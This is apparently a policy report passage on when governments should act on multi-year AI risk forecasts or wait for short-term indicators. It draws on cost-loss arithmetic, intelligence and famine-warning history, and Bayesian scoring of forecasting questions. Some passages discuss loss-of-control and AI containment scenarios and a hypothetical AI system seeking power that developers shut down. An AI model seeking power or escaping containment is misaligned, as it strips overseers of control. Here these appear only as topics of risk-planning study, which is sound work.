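Some steps in AI are irreversible in a stricter sense. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can run and modify it. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model after release and that its safeguards are easier to remove. If a warning comes after publication, g is close to zero for any measure that depends on controlling the model, so the company has to decide beforehand with the evidence it has then.

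The same arithmetic limits an indicator's value. With the cheaper measure in the invented example, a perfect indicator and a full response would reduce the expected cost to 60. The best choice without an indicator has an expected cost of 140, so monitoring can be worth at most 80. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies this reasoning to tests of models used in safety-critical work. In one example, with 100 radiographs that show a particular flaw, further checking of the model is worth at most £5,107. Testing resources should go where the information would most improve a decision, which isn't necessarily where the uncertainty is greatest.

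Richardson shows that a yes-or-no warning provides the largest share of a perfect warning's value to users who would otherwise find acting and not acting equally costly. In the invented example, this happens when the measure costs 160. Governments should therefore choose indicators according to the decisions they could change. A new test of AI capability may interest researchers but be no use to a minister who would do the same thing whatever the result.

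All of this depends on hit and false-alarm rates, which weather services and road authorities can count over hundreds of winter nights. Nobody has watched hundreds of AI systems cross a dangerous threshold, so any hit rate for an AI indicator is a judgement. An official can still ask how good the indicator would have to be, and then whether anyone can make a believable case that it meets that standard.

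### The evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe arises because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects comes slowly. The evidence is slow because researchers can't reliably explain why a model produces a given output or predict from tests how it will behave in use, and because developers know things that outsiders don't, such as what data they trained on and what went wrong in internal testing.

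In the cost-loss model, acting early risks a low e and acting late risks a low g. Even after a government has acted, e can fall. For example, some current rules use the amount of computing power used to train AI models to decide which ones need closer risk management. Developers have since found that they can also improve results by using more computing power when a model answers a question, and Bengio and colleagues think this may make such thresholds less effective. Major laws take years and the best models improve from month to month, so a rule that was sensible when drafted can miss the models it was meant for by the time it takes effect.

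Acting too early has other drawbacks. Money and staff devoted to a speculative danger aren't available for present ones. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor. Sarma and colleagues add that people tend to underestimate these drawbacks. If a disaster happens, everyone can see that the government failed to prepare, whereas the harm from excessive caution is spread over many people and years.

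This bias can reverse a decision. Suppose officials estimate that a measure will cost 100, but hidden costs bring it to 200. They would expect acting now to cost 140 in total, compared with 200 for doing nothing, when it would actually cost 240.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. It proposes addressing some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. That evidence may show that a concern was unfounded or suggest a better safeguard.

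Whether a developer can safely defer a risk depends on how suddenly capabilities appear. The DeepMind researchers expect few large jumps as long as the inputs to AI development grow continuously, although they allow that overall progress may accelerate. If they are right about jumps, developers will usually see weaker versions of a dangerous ability first. But acceleration can shorten the warning time even without jumps, and governments won't necessarily respond any faster.

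The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggested that early warning systems could ease the dilemma. Some of these systems trigger a safeguard when new evidence of risk appears, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. Requiring evidence of safety makes companies less likely to release a dangerous model because a test missed the danger, but more likely to delay a harmless model because they can't prove it is safe. The requirement makes sense when a missed danger would do much more harm than a delay, and is harder to defend for small risks.

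The dilemma also seems less stark if a government can prepare, because it can work on better evidence and a faster response without yet imposing the restriction. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to adopt measures that provide evidence sooner, including safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Some of the dilemma remains, though. Sarma and colleagues warn that many preparations won't be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are correct.

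### Which measures can go ahead now

Sarma and colleagues distinguish measures that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives from measures that depend on the date, and this distinction is a good first filter. It also applies to inaction. A government that plans to deal with job losses once they appear is assuming they will build up over years. Sarma and colleagues accept that approach for much of labour policy, but point out that the government would have to create the retraining capacity and benefit systems in advance.

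On security, they consider a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. Governments therefore need access to models before release and should plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines.

The filter leaves out cost and the quality of the available indicator, so the table adds both for six measures. The entries are rough judgements based on the cost-loss rule, because Sarma and colleagues give no costs for individual measures.

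| Measure | Cost if the forecast is wrong | Can it wait for an indicator? | What a forecast alone supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | Low, and still useful later | No, because many indicators depend on it | Build it now |
| Model security | Moderate, including slower research | Rarely, because nobody can undo a theft | Start now |
| Legal powers | Low while unused, apart from the risk of abuse | No, if passing the law takes longer than the warning time | Pass the law now and use the power later |
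| Biosecurity | Low to moderate, and much of it helps against natural outbreaks | Only partly, because stocks and surveillance take time to build | Build it now |
| Delayed deployment | Moderate, and rises with the length of the delay | Usually, if tests come before release | Prepare to delay, and decide on the test results |
| Halt to training | High, especially if rivals continue | Only after preparation | Prepare, unless the probability is high |

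Evaluation capacity is the easiest preventive measure to justify on a forecast alone. A testing institute's budget is small compared with almost any loss that would concern a government, and without people who can test models, officials would have to rely on AI companies for warnings.

To protect their models from theft, companies have to restrict who can use them and how, which slows their own researchers. But a company that waits until a model is dangerous before it starts building strong protection may leave the model exposed for months, and anyone who steals it can keep a copy permanently. A forecast that such a model is a few years away is therefore enough reason to start building that protection.

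The power to halt a training run has few drawbacks as long as ministers don't use it. The main one is that a future minister might use it for the wrong purpose. Parliament can reduce that risk by limiting when the power applies and specifying who must approve its use, and it will probably do this better before a crisis than during one.

Biosecurity includes prevention as well as preparation. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which developers kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats by removing hazardous material from the training data. Filtering costs money and can remove useful science by mistake. It also has to happen before training, so a developer who waits to test the finished model would have to retrain it at greater expense. The decision to filter therefore has to rest on a forecast of what the model would otherwise learn.

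A company can usually wait for a test before deciding to delay deployment, because it still controls the model and can hold it back within days. This is close to the case in which g equals 1. But delaying deployment doesn't address a danger that arises inside the company, for example when an unreleased model is already helping to build its successor.

The case against acting on a forecast alone is strongest for a halt to training. A halt costs 200, which brings the total for acting now to 240. Both acting now and waiting without preparation are worse than doing nothing. The only worthwhile choice is to make a fast halt possible, for instance by passing laws that authorize it and agreeing on how to check that rivals have stopped, and then to watch for a signal.

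An immediate halt becomes better than prepared waiting once the chance of a crossing exceeds 55%, if the other invented numbers stay the same. Kokotajlo's estimate of about 50% for fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 is just below that. At 50%, an immediate halt would cost 300 and prepared waiting 285. Someone who shares his forecast and thinks the indicators are a little worse than assumed here could reasonably want to halt now, and someone who puts the chance at 20% could reasonably refuse.

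### Planning around capabilities

Much of this depends on preparation, and a government still has to decide what to prepare. Mengesha and colleagues propose capability-based planning, a method borrowed from defence and homeland security. Planners start by collecting a wide range of crises, rather than ranking risks by likelihood, and ask what a government would have to be able to do in each one. A capability here means something a government can do, such as cutting off a dangerous model's access to computing power.

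The researchers began with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each kind they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. This helps avoid having too many similar scenarios. An American planning exercise in the 2000s used 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and its list of capabilities was also weighted toward terrorism.

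For each scenario, they then rated whether each government capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored how much each relevant capability would help and how much it would harm others. The question about using a capability in time is a rough test of whether g is already high enough.

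For twelve of the thirteen capabilities rated, governments generally couldn't improvise in time. Existing institutions could absorb part of a biological or cyber crisis, but they were much less ready for loss of control or concentration of power. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed twelve of the thirteen capabilities at once. In those scenarios, a government could spend heavily on eleven of the twelve and still be unable to respond, which a single number for g doesn't show.

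The most useful finding is that mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came out at or near the top under most of the rules the researchers tried for choosing which capabilities to build. These rules included one that favours anything helpful in many futures and one that counts only capabilities without a substitute. If this finding holds up, officials who disagree about the risk could still agree on a first set of preparations, including inexpensive ones such as deciding in advance which institution leads in each kind of crisis.

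The ranking changed under a rule that counted only capabilities able to alter the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions often helps but seldom stops the harm by itself, and it met that standard in 4% of scenarios. Containing AI systems already in use met it in 32%.

These results are tentative. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself without a large panel of experts. Leaving out probabilities still requires judgement, because every scenario then counts equally and the result depends on which scenarios are chosen. The method also doesn't show how much to spend or when. Mengesha and colleagues say that it identifies what a government should hold but specifies no triggers. Those spending decisions still require a forecast, since a capability that takes five years to build is urgent if the threshold is four years away and less so if it is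 fifteen.

### Can a large enough loss justify anything?

If L is large enough, p × e × L exceeds any cost, even when the probability is tiny. A critic can reasonably object that a rule like this will justify every precaution someone connects to human extinction, and Sarma and colleagues raise this worry themselves.

The arithmetic partly supports the critic. If the loss in the invented example is 10,000 instead of 1,000, acting now on the cheaper measure costs 500, and preparing and waiting costs 759. Acting now becomes the better choice once the loss exceeds about 1,900. Misjudging the loss by a factor of two can therefore lead to the wrong choice about whether to wait, and estimates of the harm from advanced AI differ by far more than that.

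However, a large loss also magnifies the damage from a measure that backfires. Suppose the loss is 100,000 and a halt in one country would avert 1% of it. With a 20% chance of a crossing, the halt is worth up to 200. If the halt lets a less careful developer take the lead and makes the expected loss 1% larger, it does 200 of harm on top of its cost. The size of a catastrophe is not evidence that a measure makes it less likely, so anyone defending the measure needs to show that separately.

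Each precaution also reduces the harm that the next one can prevent. In the original example, a measure that averts 80% of the loss reduces the expected harm from 200 to 40. A second measure that averts 80% of the remainder saves only 32, so it isn't worth 100, although it would have been if it had come first. This reply is weaker when losses are very large, but it still applies, because officials still have to compare measures and pay for the most effective ones first.

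Preparing for the worst case may also require less than the critic fears. Mengesha and colleagues looked for capabilities that the existential scenarios in their pilot required but global catastrophes did not. They found only one group, the ability to contain computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. Rating the other 52 capabilities could lengthen the list, but the exercise shows that planners can turn a vague fear of catastrophe into specific measures whose cost can be estimated.

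A further safeguard, drawn from established risk management, is to set the criteria for acceptable risk before assessing any particular danger. A government that has already said how much risk it will tolerate will find it harder to justify unlimited spending. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) caution in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that frontier AI risk management still lacks a stable scientific consensus, and that some emerging safety practices for advanced AI fit poorly with established methods. Criteria set now would therefore need regular revision.

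Despite these replies, a low-probability catastrophe still matters. As Richardson acknowledges, the cost-loss model assumes a user who cares only about the average over many occasions. A council that grits roads too often one winter can make up for it the next, but a society may get only one chance with a catastrophic AI system. Zhu and colleagues also note that money is a poor measure of some losses, such as loss of life. A government can sensibly pay somewhat more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster it couldn't recover from, just as people buy house insurance knowing that the insurer expects to profit.

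## What war, famine and flood warnings show

Any hit rate for an AI indicator is still a matter of judgement, but officials have responded to other kinds of warning for decades. Intelligence agencies and aid organisations often have to choose whether to act on a general forecast or wait for a specific sign, and researchers have studied many cases in which they chose badly.

### Strategic and tactical warning

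*Strategic warning* alerts officials that a threat exists or is growing, early enough for them to change their general defences. *Tactical warning* concerns a particular attack, including who will carry it out, where and when. Davis explains in *Strategic Warning* (2003), a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, that strategic warning relies on inference and comes well before any sign of a specific incident.

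A multi-year forecast of AI risk is a kind of strategic warning, and a short-term indicator is closer to tactical warning. The match is imperfect because a test may show that a model could soon help an attacker without identifying the attacker or the target. Still, the claim that a forecast justifies only preparation until nearer signs appear has an equivalent in intelligence work, where strategic warning is enough to prepare but prevention needs tactical warning.

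### What stopped surprise attacks

After a surprise attack, investigators usually find that somebody had warned of it. The common explanation for why the attack still succeeded is that the important warnings got lost among irrelevant ones, or that analysts failed to connect them. Dahl, a former US Navy intelligence officer, tests this explanation in his 2013 book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* by comparing attacks that succeeded with attacks that defenders stopped.

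| Case | Result | Intelligence beforehand | Response of decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Japan achieved surprise | General warnings of war, little on the raid itself | Unreceptive |
| Midway, 1942 | The US Navy surprised the Japanese fleet | Specific information on Japanese plans | Receptive |
| New York bomb plot, 1993 | Authorities foiled it | Specific enough to act on | Receptive |
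| US embassies in East Africa, 1998 | The bombings succeeded | Known hostile intent, but no sufficiently specific warning | Little attention |
| 11 September 2001 | The attacks succeeded | Many threat reports, none about the actual plot | Unreceptive |

Dahl concluded that defenders succeeded when they had precise tactical intelligence and decision-makers willing to listen and act, rather than through more imagination or better analysis. In a Belfer Center policy brief, he added that such intelligence is most likely to come from local and domestic sources.

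*Warnings Unheeded, Again* (Dahl, 2020) applies the argument to COVID-19. Months before the outbreak, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners held an exercise simulating a pandemic of a new coronavirus. But in the first weeks of the outbreak, Chinese officials delayed reports of the disease, and the virus then spread in the United States at levels too low for monitoring systems to detect.

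In the interview *Erik Dahl* (Georgetown University Press, 2023), Dahl explained why general warnings rarely move leaders. In January 2019 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, warned Congress about a pandemic, but in the same testimony he also warned about cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change. Even an official who wanted to act would have struggled to know where to start.

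This supports waiting for an indicator before imposing a burdensome restriction on AI. But both successes in the table came soon after a disaster. Midway was six months after Pearl Harbor, and the authorities foiled the New York plot in the same year as the first World Trade Center bombing. Officials may have listened to warnings because they had just seen what happened when they didn't, and relying on a disaster to make them receptive is a poor approach when the harm can't be undone.

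Reviewing Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* in ASPJ, a US Air Force journal, Herman Reinhold found the main comparisons convincing but thought Dahl treated nine further cases too briefly. These cases range from the Korean War to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and Dahl considers them only from the American side. For the 1973 Yom Kippur War, for example, he asks why American analysts missed the attack, but not whether Israel's leaders listened to their own analysts. Reinhold also pointed out that even a receptive American government might have had no way to stop the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan.

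Another reviewer of *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Jamie Sculerati, argued in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* that Dahl overlooks who receives the warning. Military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information from a source they trust. Law enforcement officials have to build a case for court, so they often set such information aside. Dahl could have tested the two explanations against each other by including terrorist attacks on military targets, such as the 2000 attack on the USS Cole, but he left them out.

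Successes are also hard to count. Dahl lists unsuccessful plots against American targets from 1987 to 2012. Such a list is likely to include a plot that police broke up after a tip, but it may miss one that the plotters dropped because the target looked well guarded. The comparison could therefore make tactical intelligence look more important than general defences. Ikani (2025) notes in *Beyond the Binary* that a successful warning can similarly look like a false alarm, because the response prevents the event.

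### Preparing for surprise

Davis argues that tactical warning is limited because no intelligence service can penetrate every plot and attackers learn from earlier attempts how to achieve surprise. Governments can make tactical surprise less common but can't eliminate it, so they have to use strategic warning to prepare before specific signs appear.

Davis compares acting on strategic warning to protecting a house. The owner can't know when a burglar will come, but can still install lights, stronger locks and an alarm. The alarm mainly limits the damage, but the locks can prevent the burglary. Strategic warning can therefore justify some prevention as well as preparation, as long as the preventive measures work against a whole class of attacks. Before 11 September, for instance, studies had recommended tougher checks on air passengers, which would have made many plots harder.

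Davis finds that intelligence agencies gave strategic warning of a major al-Qaeda attack, and that many responsible officials received the warning and believed it. But the government didn't adopt adequate protective measures, because these officials were unwilling to accept the expense, the inconvenience to the public and the opposition from interest groups. A more accurate forecast might not have helped, since they already believed the warning.

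Dahl and Davis disagree less than they seem to, because Dahl mainly explains how defenders stop a particular attack, while Davis wants to limit the damage from attacks that defenders don't see coming. Davis cites scholars who argue that a well-prepared government with no specific warning will limit the damage better than a warned government that hasn't prepared. In the cost-loss calculation, too, waiting for an indicator without preparing was rarely worthwhile.

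They differ more on where to put extra effort. Davis wants more analysts working on strategic warning, and wants policymakers to help choose topics and monitor trends from the start. This could address Dahl's complaint about long lists of threats, because the people who have to act would help decide which threats come first.

### When is a warning specific enough?

Governments that wait for tactical warning need to know what it will look like. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes a meeting where American military planners tried to define an unmistakable sign of approaching war. After more than 90 minutes, they were no closer to agreement and, if anything, further apart.

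Unlike Dahl, Copple thinks that American commanders had ample warning before Pearl Harbor but kept waiting for certainty. The Navy had issued a war warning ten days earlier, and an hour before the attack radar operators reported aircraft approaching Oahu. The officer on duty assumed they were American bombers and told the operators to disregard them. But Dahl's view also has some support, because the Navy's analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to strike Malaya. The commanders knew that war was close but not where it would begin.

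The Yom Kippur War is a clearer example of a badly chosen indicator. Israel planned on 48 hours of unmistakable warning, enough time to call up its reserves and move them to the border. Israeli intelligence watched Egypt's airfields because Egyptian military doctrine was to open a war with a large bombing campaign. But Egypt had judged Israel's air defences too strong and planned to send ground forces across the Suez Canal first.

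Egypt had also spent years making the signs of an attack look normal. It held exercises near the canal every year, so Israeli analysts came to expect a surge of troops there. Days before the attack, Egypt announced that it had released 20,000 reservists. Israel began a partial call-up only on the morning of 6 October, the day the war started.

An indicator tied to one expected route can therefore miss a threat that arrives by another. Copple would base plans on ambiguous warning, taking account of how ready the adversary is to start a war, though this makes false alarms more likely. Ikani notes that Israel's leaders received warnings in 1973 but hesitated to mobilise, partly because doing so would hurt the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

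### Accurate warnings and limited responses

Ikani, who studies intelligence at Leiden University, objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures. She grades three things separately, on a five-point scale from full success to complete failure: whether analysts understood the threat, whether the warning reached the right people in time, and whether decision-makers took it seriously. She applied this method to three cases, using 23 public records and other published material.

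| Case | Analysis | Communication | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in Britain | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea, as seen by the EU | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |

The election case shows how an accurate warning can fail to prompt quick action. American agencies knew in 2015 that Russian hackers had entered the Democratic National Committee's computers. When an FBI agent telephoned the committee that September, the operator put him through to the general help desk. An employee who later spoke to him doubted that he worked for the FBI. The committee didn't cooperate fully until June 2016, and the following month WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails.

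Before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, warnings reached the highest EU forum for foreign policy. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers had repeatedly raised the danger, but other officials dismissed them as hawks on Russia. Several governments' energy ties with Russia also gave them a reason to doubt the warnings.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the strongest evidence that even sufficiently specific warnings may not lead to prevention. American and British intelligence services warned their governments about three months before Russia invaded on 24 February. By December 2021, American officials believed that Russia had 70,000 troops in place and could assemble 175,000. Copple treats the movement of forces towards the border as the intermediate, operational stage of warning, and the field hospitals set up there by 19 February as tactical warning.

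The governments that believed the warning used some of the time well, training and equipping Ukrainian forces, supplying anti-tank weapons and trying to unite NATO. But a former US intelligence officer points out in The Cipher Brief that the most consequential sanctions and most of the increase in lethal aid came only after the invasion. His own team had made a similar forecast for a large company, which moved its people out of danger beforehand. Moving them was much cheaper than sanctions and needed no agreement among allies.

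Other governments didn't believe the warning. Ikani attributes the doubts in Paris and Berlin partly to memories of the American intelligence failure over Iraq. France's military intelligence service thought Russia wouldn't try to conquer Ukraine because its losses would be too great. It was right about the losses, but Russia invaded anyway. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, worried instead that talk of invasion was causing panic and damaging the economy.

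American officials had suggested 20 January and 16 February as possible dates for an invasion, but both passed without one. Analysts also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall quickly, which may have made weapons deliveries seem less worthwhile. A government that won't act unless a warning gets the date right as well as the event may therefore wait too long, even when its intelligence is unusually good.

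Ikani still counts the American warning as a success because the Biden administration received it in time, accepted it and could consider what to do. By her definition, a warning can succeed without preventing anything. This standard is fair to the analysts, but someone deciding whether to rely on AI indicators needs the stricter test of whether the response would come in time. The case also does not show that earlier sanctions would have worked, since Vladimir Putin might have invaded anyway.

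The officer in The Cipher Brief gives three reasons why correct warnings often lead to little action. An official who acts on a false alarm takes the blame personally, while many people share the blame for inaction. Many decision-makers have little training in turning a probability into a decision. Often nobody has the job of converting a warning into a preventive measure.

### Somalia and the Bangladesh floods

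Famine forecasters face no enemy trying to deceive them, yet their warnings still fail to bring prompt action. In August 2010 the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network began warning that poor rains threatened Somalia. The October–December rains failed. In March 2011 the network warned that famine was possible if the April–June rains failed too, and they did. The United Nations declared a famine in two regions of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011, eleven months after the first warnings.

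Donors sharply increased their funding only after the declaration. They had reason to be cautious, because the armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and might have diverted the aid.

The famine declaration was a poor signal to wait for. The United Nations declares a famine only when hunger, malnutrition and deaths have all passed set levels, including more than two deaths per 10,000 people each day. Donors who waited for the declaration had no warning time left, because the harm was already under way.

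Humanitarian agencies have since tried to remove the delay by agreeing on the response in advance. Under *forecast-based finance*, an agency chooses the forecast level at which it will release money, decides what the money will pay for, and secures the funds before any danger appears. In many schemes, a seasonal forecast months ahead triggers preparations, such as updating lists of recipients and checking supplies, and a short-range forecast days ahead releases the main funds.

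An invented example shows how responding in two stages can save money. Suppose readiness costs 5 and the full response costs another 95. The seasonal forecast signals danger in 30% of years, and the short-range forecast confirms it in 10% of all years. An agency that launched the full response on every seasonal warning would spend an average of 0.3 × 100 = 30 a year. An agency that prepared on the seasonal warning and launched the full response only after confirmation would spend 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 95 = 11. The saving is worthwhile only if the short-range forecast leaves enough time to act and rarely misses a flood.

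The United Nations used a two-stage plan for the Bangladesh floods of 2020, with shorter forecasts because river floods develop quickly. On 4 July, a forecast of severe flooding on the Jamuna River met the threshold for preparing. On 11 July, a shorter-range forecast met the threshold for acting, and the UN's emergency fund released money. The World Food Programme used part of it to send cash to households at risk.

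A household that has cash before a flood can buy food or move its animals without borrowing on bad terms. To show that early payment helps more than ordinary aid, though, an evaluator would have to compare such households with others that received the same money later. The scheme was meant to reduce the harm from a flood and couldn't stop the flood itself, so it was preparation rather than prevention.

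### What carries over to AI

The two-stage design suits AI well. A multi-year forecast would start the readiness work, and a short-term indicator would trigger the burdensome step. Some AI companies have adopted similar triggers. As in Bangladesh, the important part is to settle the funding, the authority to act and the signal for action beforehand. Copple's planners couldn't agree on what counted as unmistakable warning even in a quiet meeting room, and officials are unlikely to find it easier in a crisis.

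Governments should also watch for more than one route to the same danger. If they expect AI research to accelerate only after models can replace human programmers, they could repeat Israel's mistake in 1973, when it expected Egypt to attack only after gaining the air power to strike Israeli airfields. A company might speed up its research substantially while it still relies on human programmers.

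AI is easier to watch than an army in one respect, because AI developers announce what they are trying to build, while Japan and Egypt hid their plans. Officials therefore need less intelligence about developers' aims and more about their progress, which companies can keep private for months. Dahl found that useful warnings tend to come from people on the ground, which is a reason to have inspectors and protected whistleblowers inside the companies.

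The humanitarian record is harder to apply to AI. Flood forecasters have long records of river levels, and aid agencies know which months bring the rains, so they can check how often a trigger would have fired in past years and adjust it. AI has no season and no base rate for crossing dangerous thresholds, and each threshold may be crossed only once. A government can give an AI trigger the same structure as a flood trigger, but it lacks the evidence that forecasters use to decide where to set it.

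Who receives the warning also matters. A regulator who has to defend in court a decision to halt a training run is more like Sculerati's law enforcement officials than his military commanders, and may discard early, ambiguous evidence. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by specifying in advance what evidence is enough to justify a temporary measure.

The largest difference with AI is that the party receiving the warning often profits from the hazard. Flood forecasters have no financial interest in a flood, but the ability that makes an AI company's model dangerous may also be one that customers will pay for or that speeds up the company's own research. The nearest parallel is the European governments with energy ties to Russia in 2014, which resisted warnings that had reached them in time. If only the company reads the indicator and decides whether to respond, even a precise warning may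 not lead to prevention.

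## Which short-term results would change a multi-year forecast

Before anyone starts watching an indicator, an official can work out how much it would change a forecast. The calculation uses three numbers from the cost-loss model: the probability p that an AI system crosses the threshold, the hit rate h and the false alarm rate f. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. If the indicator fires, the new probability is

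p × h ÷ [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

If it stays silent, the new probability is

p × (1 − h) ÷ [p × (1 − h) + (1 − p) × (1 − f)]

The invented indicator in the cost-loss example has p at 20%, h at 80% and f at 10%. In 1,000 cases with those rates, a crossing happens in 200, and the indicator fires beforehand in 160 of them. It also fires in 80 of the 800 cases without a crossing. Of the 240 alarms, 160 are true, so an alarm raises the probability of a crossing from 20% to 67%. The indicator does not fire in the other 760 cases, and a crossing still happens in 40 of them, so having no alarm lowers the probability to about 5%.

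This indicator is informative because it fires eight times as often before a crossing as it does without one. If it fired in every case, there would be 1,000 alarms and 200 crossings, and the probability of a crossing after an alarm would still be 20%. Some popular measures of AI progress come close to firing in every case. Sarma and colleagues note that people who expect today's methods to lead to AGI and people who expect those methods to hit a limit both predict rising benchmark scores. Another rise therefore does little to show which group is right.

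A lack of change can be equally uninformative. By early 2026, AI had had little visible effect on national productivity statistics. That is consistent with slow adoption by firms, but also with the early stages of a large change, since electricity took decades to raise measured productivity.

How far a forecast should move also depends on the starting probability. An official who starts at 2% should rise only to 14% when the hypothetical indicator gives an alarm. A second alarm from an equally good indicator would take the official who started at 20% from 67% to 94%, but only if the two indicators' errors are independent. Two benchmarks may give false alarms together if the answers to both have leaked into a model's training data.

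### Five tests of an indicator

A useful indicator helps distinguish between the scenarios, leaves enough time to respond, is visible to someone who can act, is hard to game, and is relevant to a decision. Bayes' rule accounts only for the first of these properties.

Indicators that clearly separate one outcome from another often give little warning, because the clearest evidence of a disaster usually comes once it is under way, as with the famine declaration in Somalia. AI benchmarks can instead stop being useful too early. The leading ones often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to tell apart, so an official may lose the indicator before the threshold is near.

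Much of the best evidence on AI's role in AI research consists of AI companies' internal productivity figures and records of code changes, so people outside those companies may not be able to see it.

Gaming is a problem wherever a good score is worth money. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard but released a substantially different one. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Keeping test questions secret and replacing them often makes gaming harder, especially if the people who run the test don't work for the companies being tested.

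The last test is whether any result would change what the official does. In the invented example, a measure that costs 30 is worth taking at any probability above about 4%. The official would take it even without an alarm, and so has no reason to wait for the result. A measure that costs 600 is worth taking only above 75%, and the probability stays below that even after an alarm. The indicator separates the scenarios well, but it would not change the decision on either measure.

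### Searching for informative questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how much particular events would change forecasts of AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. They then named events, usually for three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this estimate substantially. A conditional tree is a diagram of these answers, in which each event splits the future into two branches and each branch ends in a revised probability of extinction.

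Question writers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions with exact conditions. One is whether AI systems will shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030. The answer would be yes if, for example, AI systems in some country kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute answering each question, and the researchers used their answers to help choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then considered this list at length, while 11 experts worried about AI each answered a random part of it. For each event, they estimated how likely it was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

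The researchers scored each question by the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average:

score = 1 − (expected uncertainty after the answer ÷ uncertainty now)

They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) for a yes-or-no event with probability p. It is highest when p is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. A question's score is the average percentage by which its answer reduces this uncertainty, from 0% for an irrelevant question to 100% for one that settles the matter. The invented indicator reduces uncertainty about a crossing from 0.72 to an average of 0.45, so its score is 38%.

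The real questions scored far lower, as the table shows for seven of them.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters' average score | Experts' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of finance, voting, travel, the internet or housing | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
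| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that pathogens able to cause extinction will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and reliably aligned with human intentions | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes a version of the Turing test that two technologists have bet on | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
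| Companies let AI make purchases by itself on a large scale | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The Turing test question was already popular on forecasting platforms. The superforecasters rated ten such questions and 13 from the interviews, and nine of the interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Careful interviewing therefore seems to produce better indicators than choosing popular questions does.

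The ranking within the list is much less secure. The high score for AI shutting people out of ordinary life came mainly from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that person, the average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%. No two questions differed significantly in either group.

The choice of questions for the shorter list was also unreliable. As a check, the researchers included a question picked at random from those with poor preliminary ratings. It was the question about AI purchases, and the experts ranked it second among the 2030 questions. The questions that nobody examined closely may include better indicators.

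The questions' dates are a bigger problem for early warning. The experts' average score was 0.63% for questions with a 2030 deadline and 5.9% for those with later deadlines. They expected to learn comparatively little from the next few years, although many people worried about AI expect it to advance quickly. The experts' highest-scoring question doesn't resolve until 2070, and the superforecasters' resolves as yes only after a million deaths. The scores measure how much an answer is expected to change the forecast but don't account for warning time, so a government that picked the highest-scoring questions could be watching for events that come too late.

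Several events together would have a larger effect. Seven superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction for every combination of outcomes on four high-scoring questions. Their average estimate would rise from 0.94% to about 10% if all four turned out badly, and fall to about 0.3% if none did.

All these scores depend on forecasters correctly predicting how they would change their minds. Many at first gave probabilities that contradicted one another, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that little evidence shows whether conditional forecasts are accurate. They suggest asking the participants again from 2030, once the first questions have resolved. The institute also opened the four most informative questions to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), each paired with the question about extinction.

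### Why the two sides stayed apart

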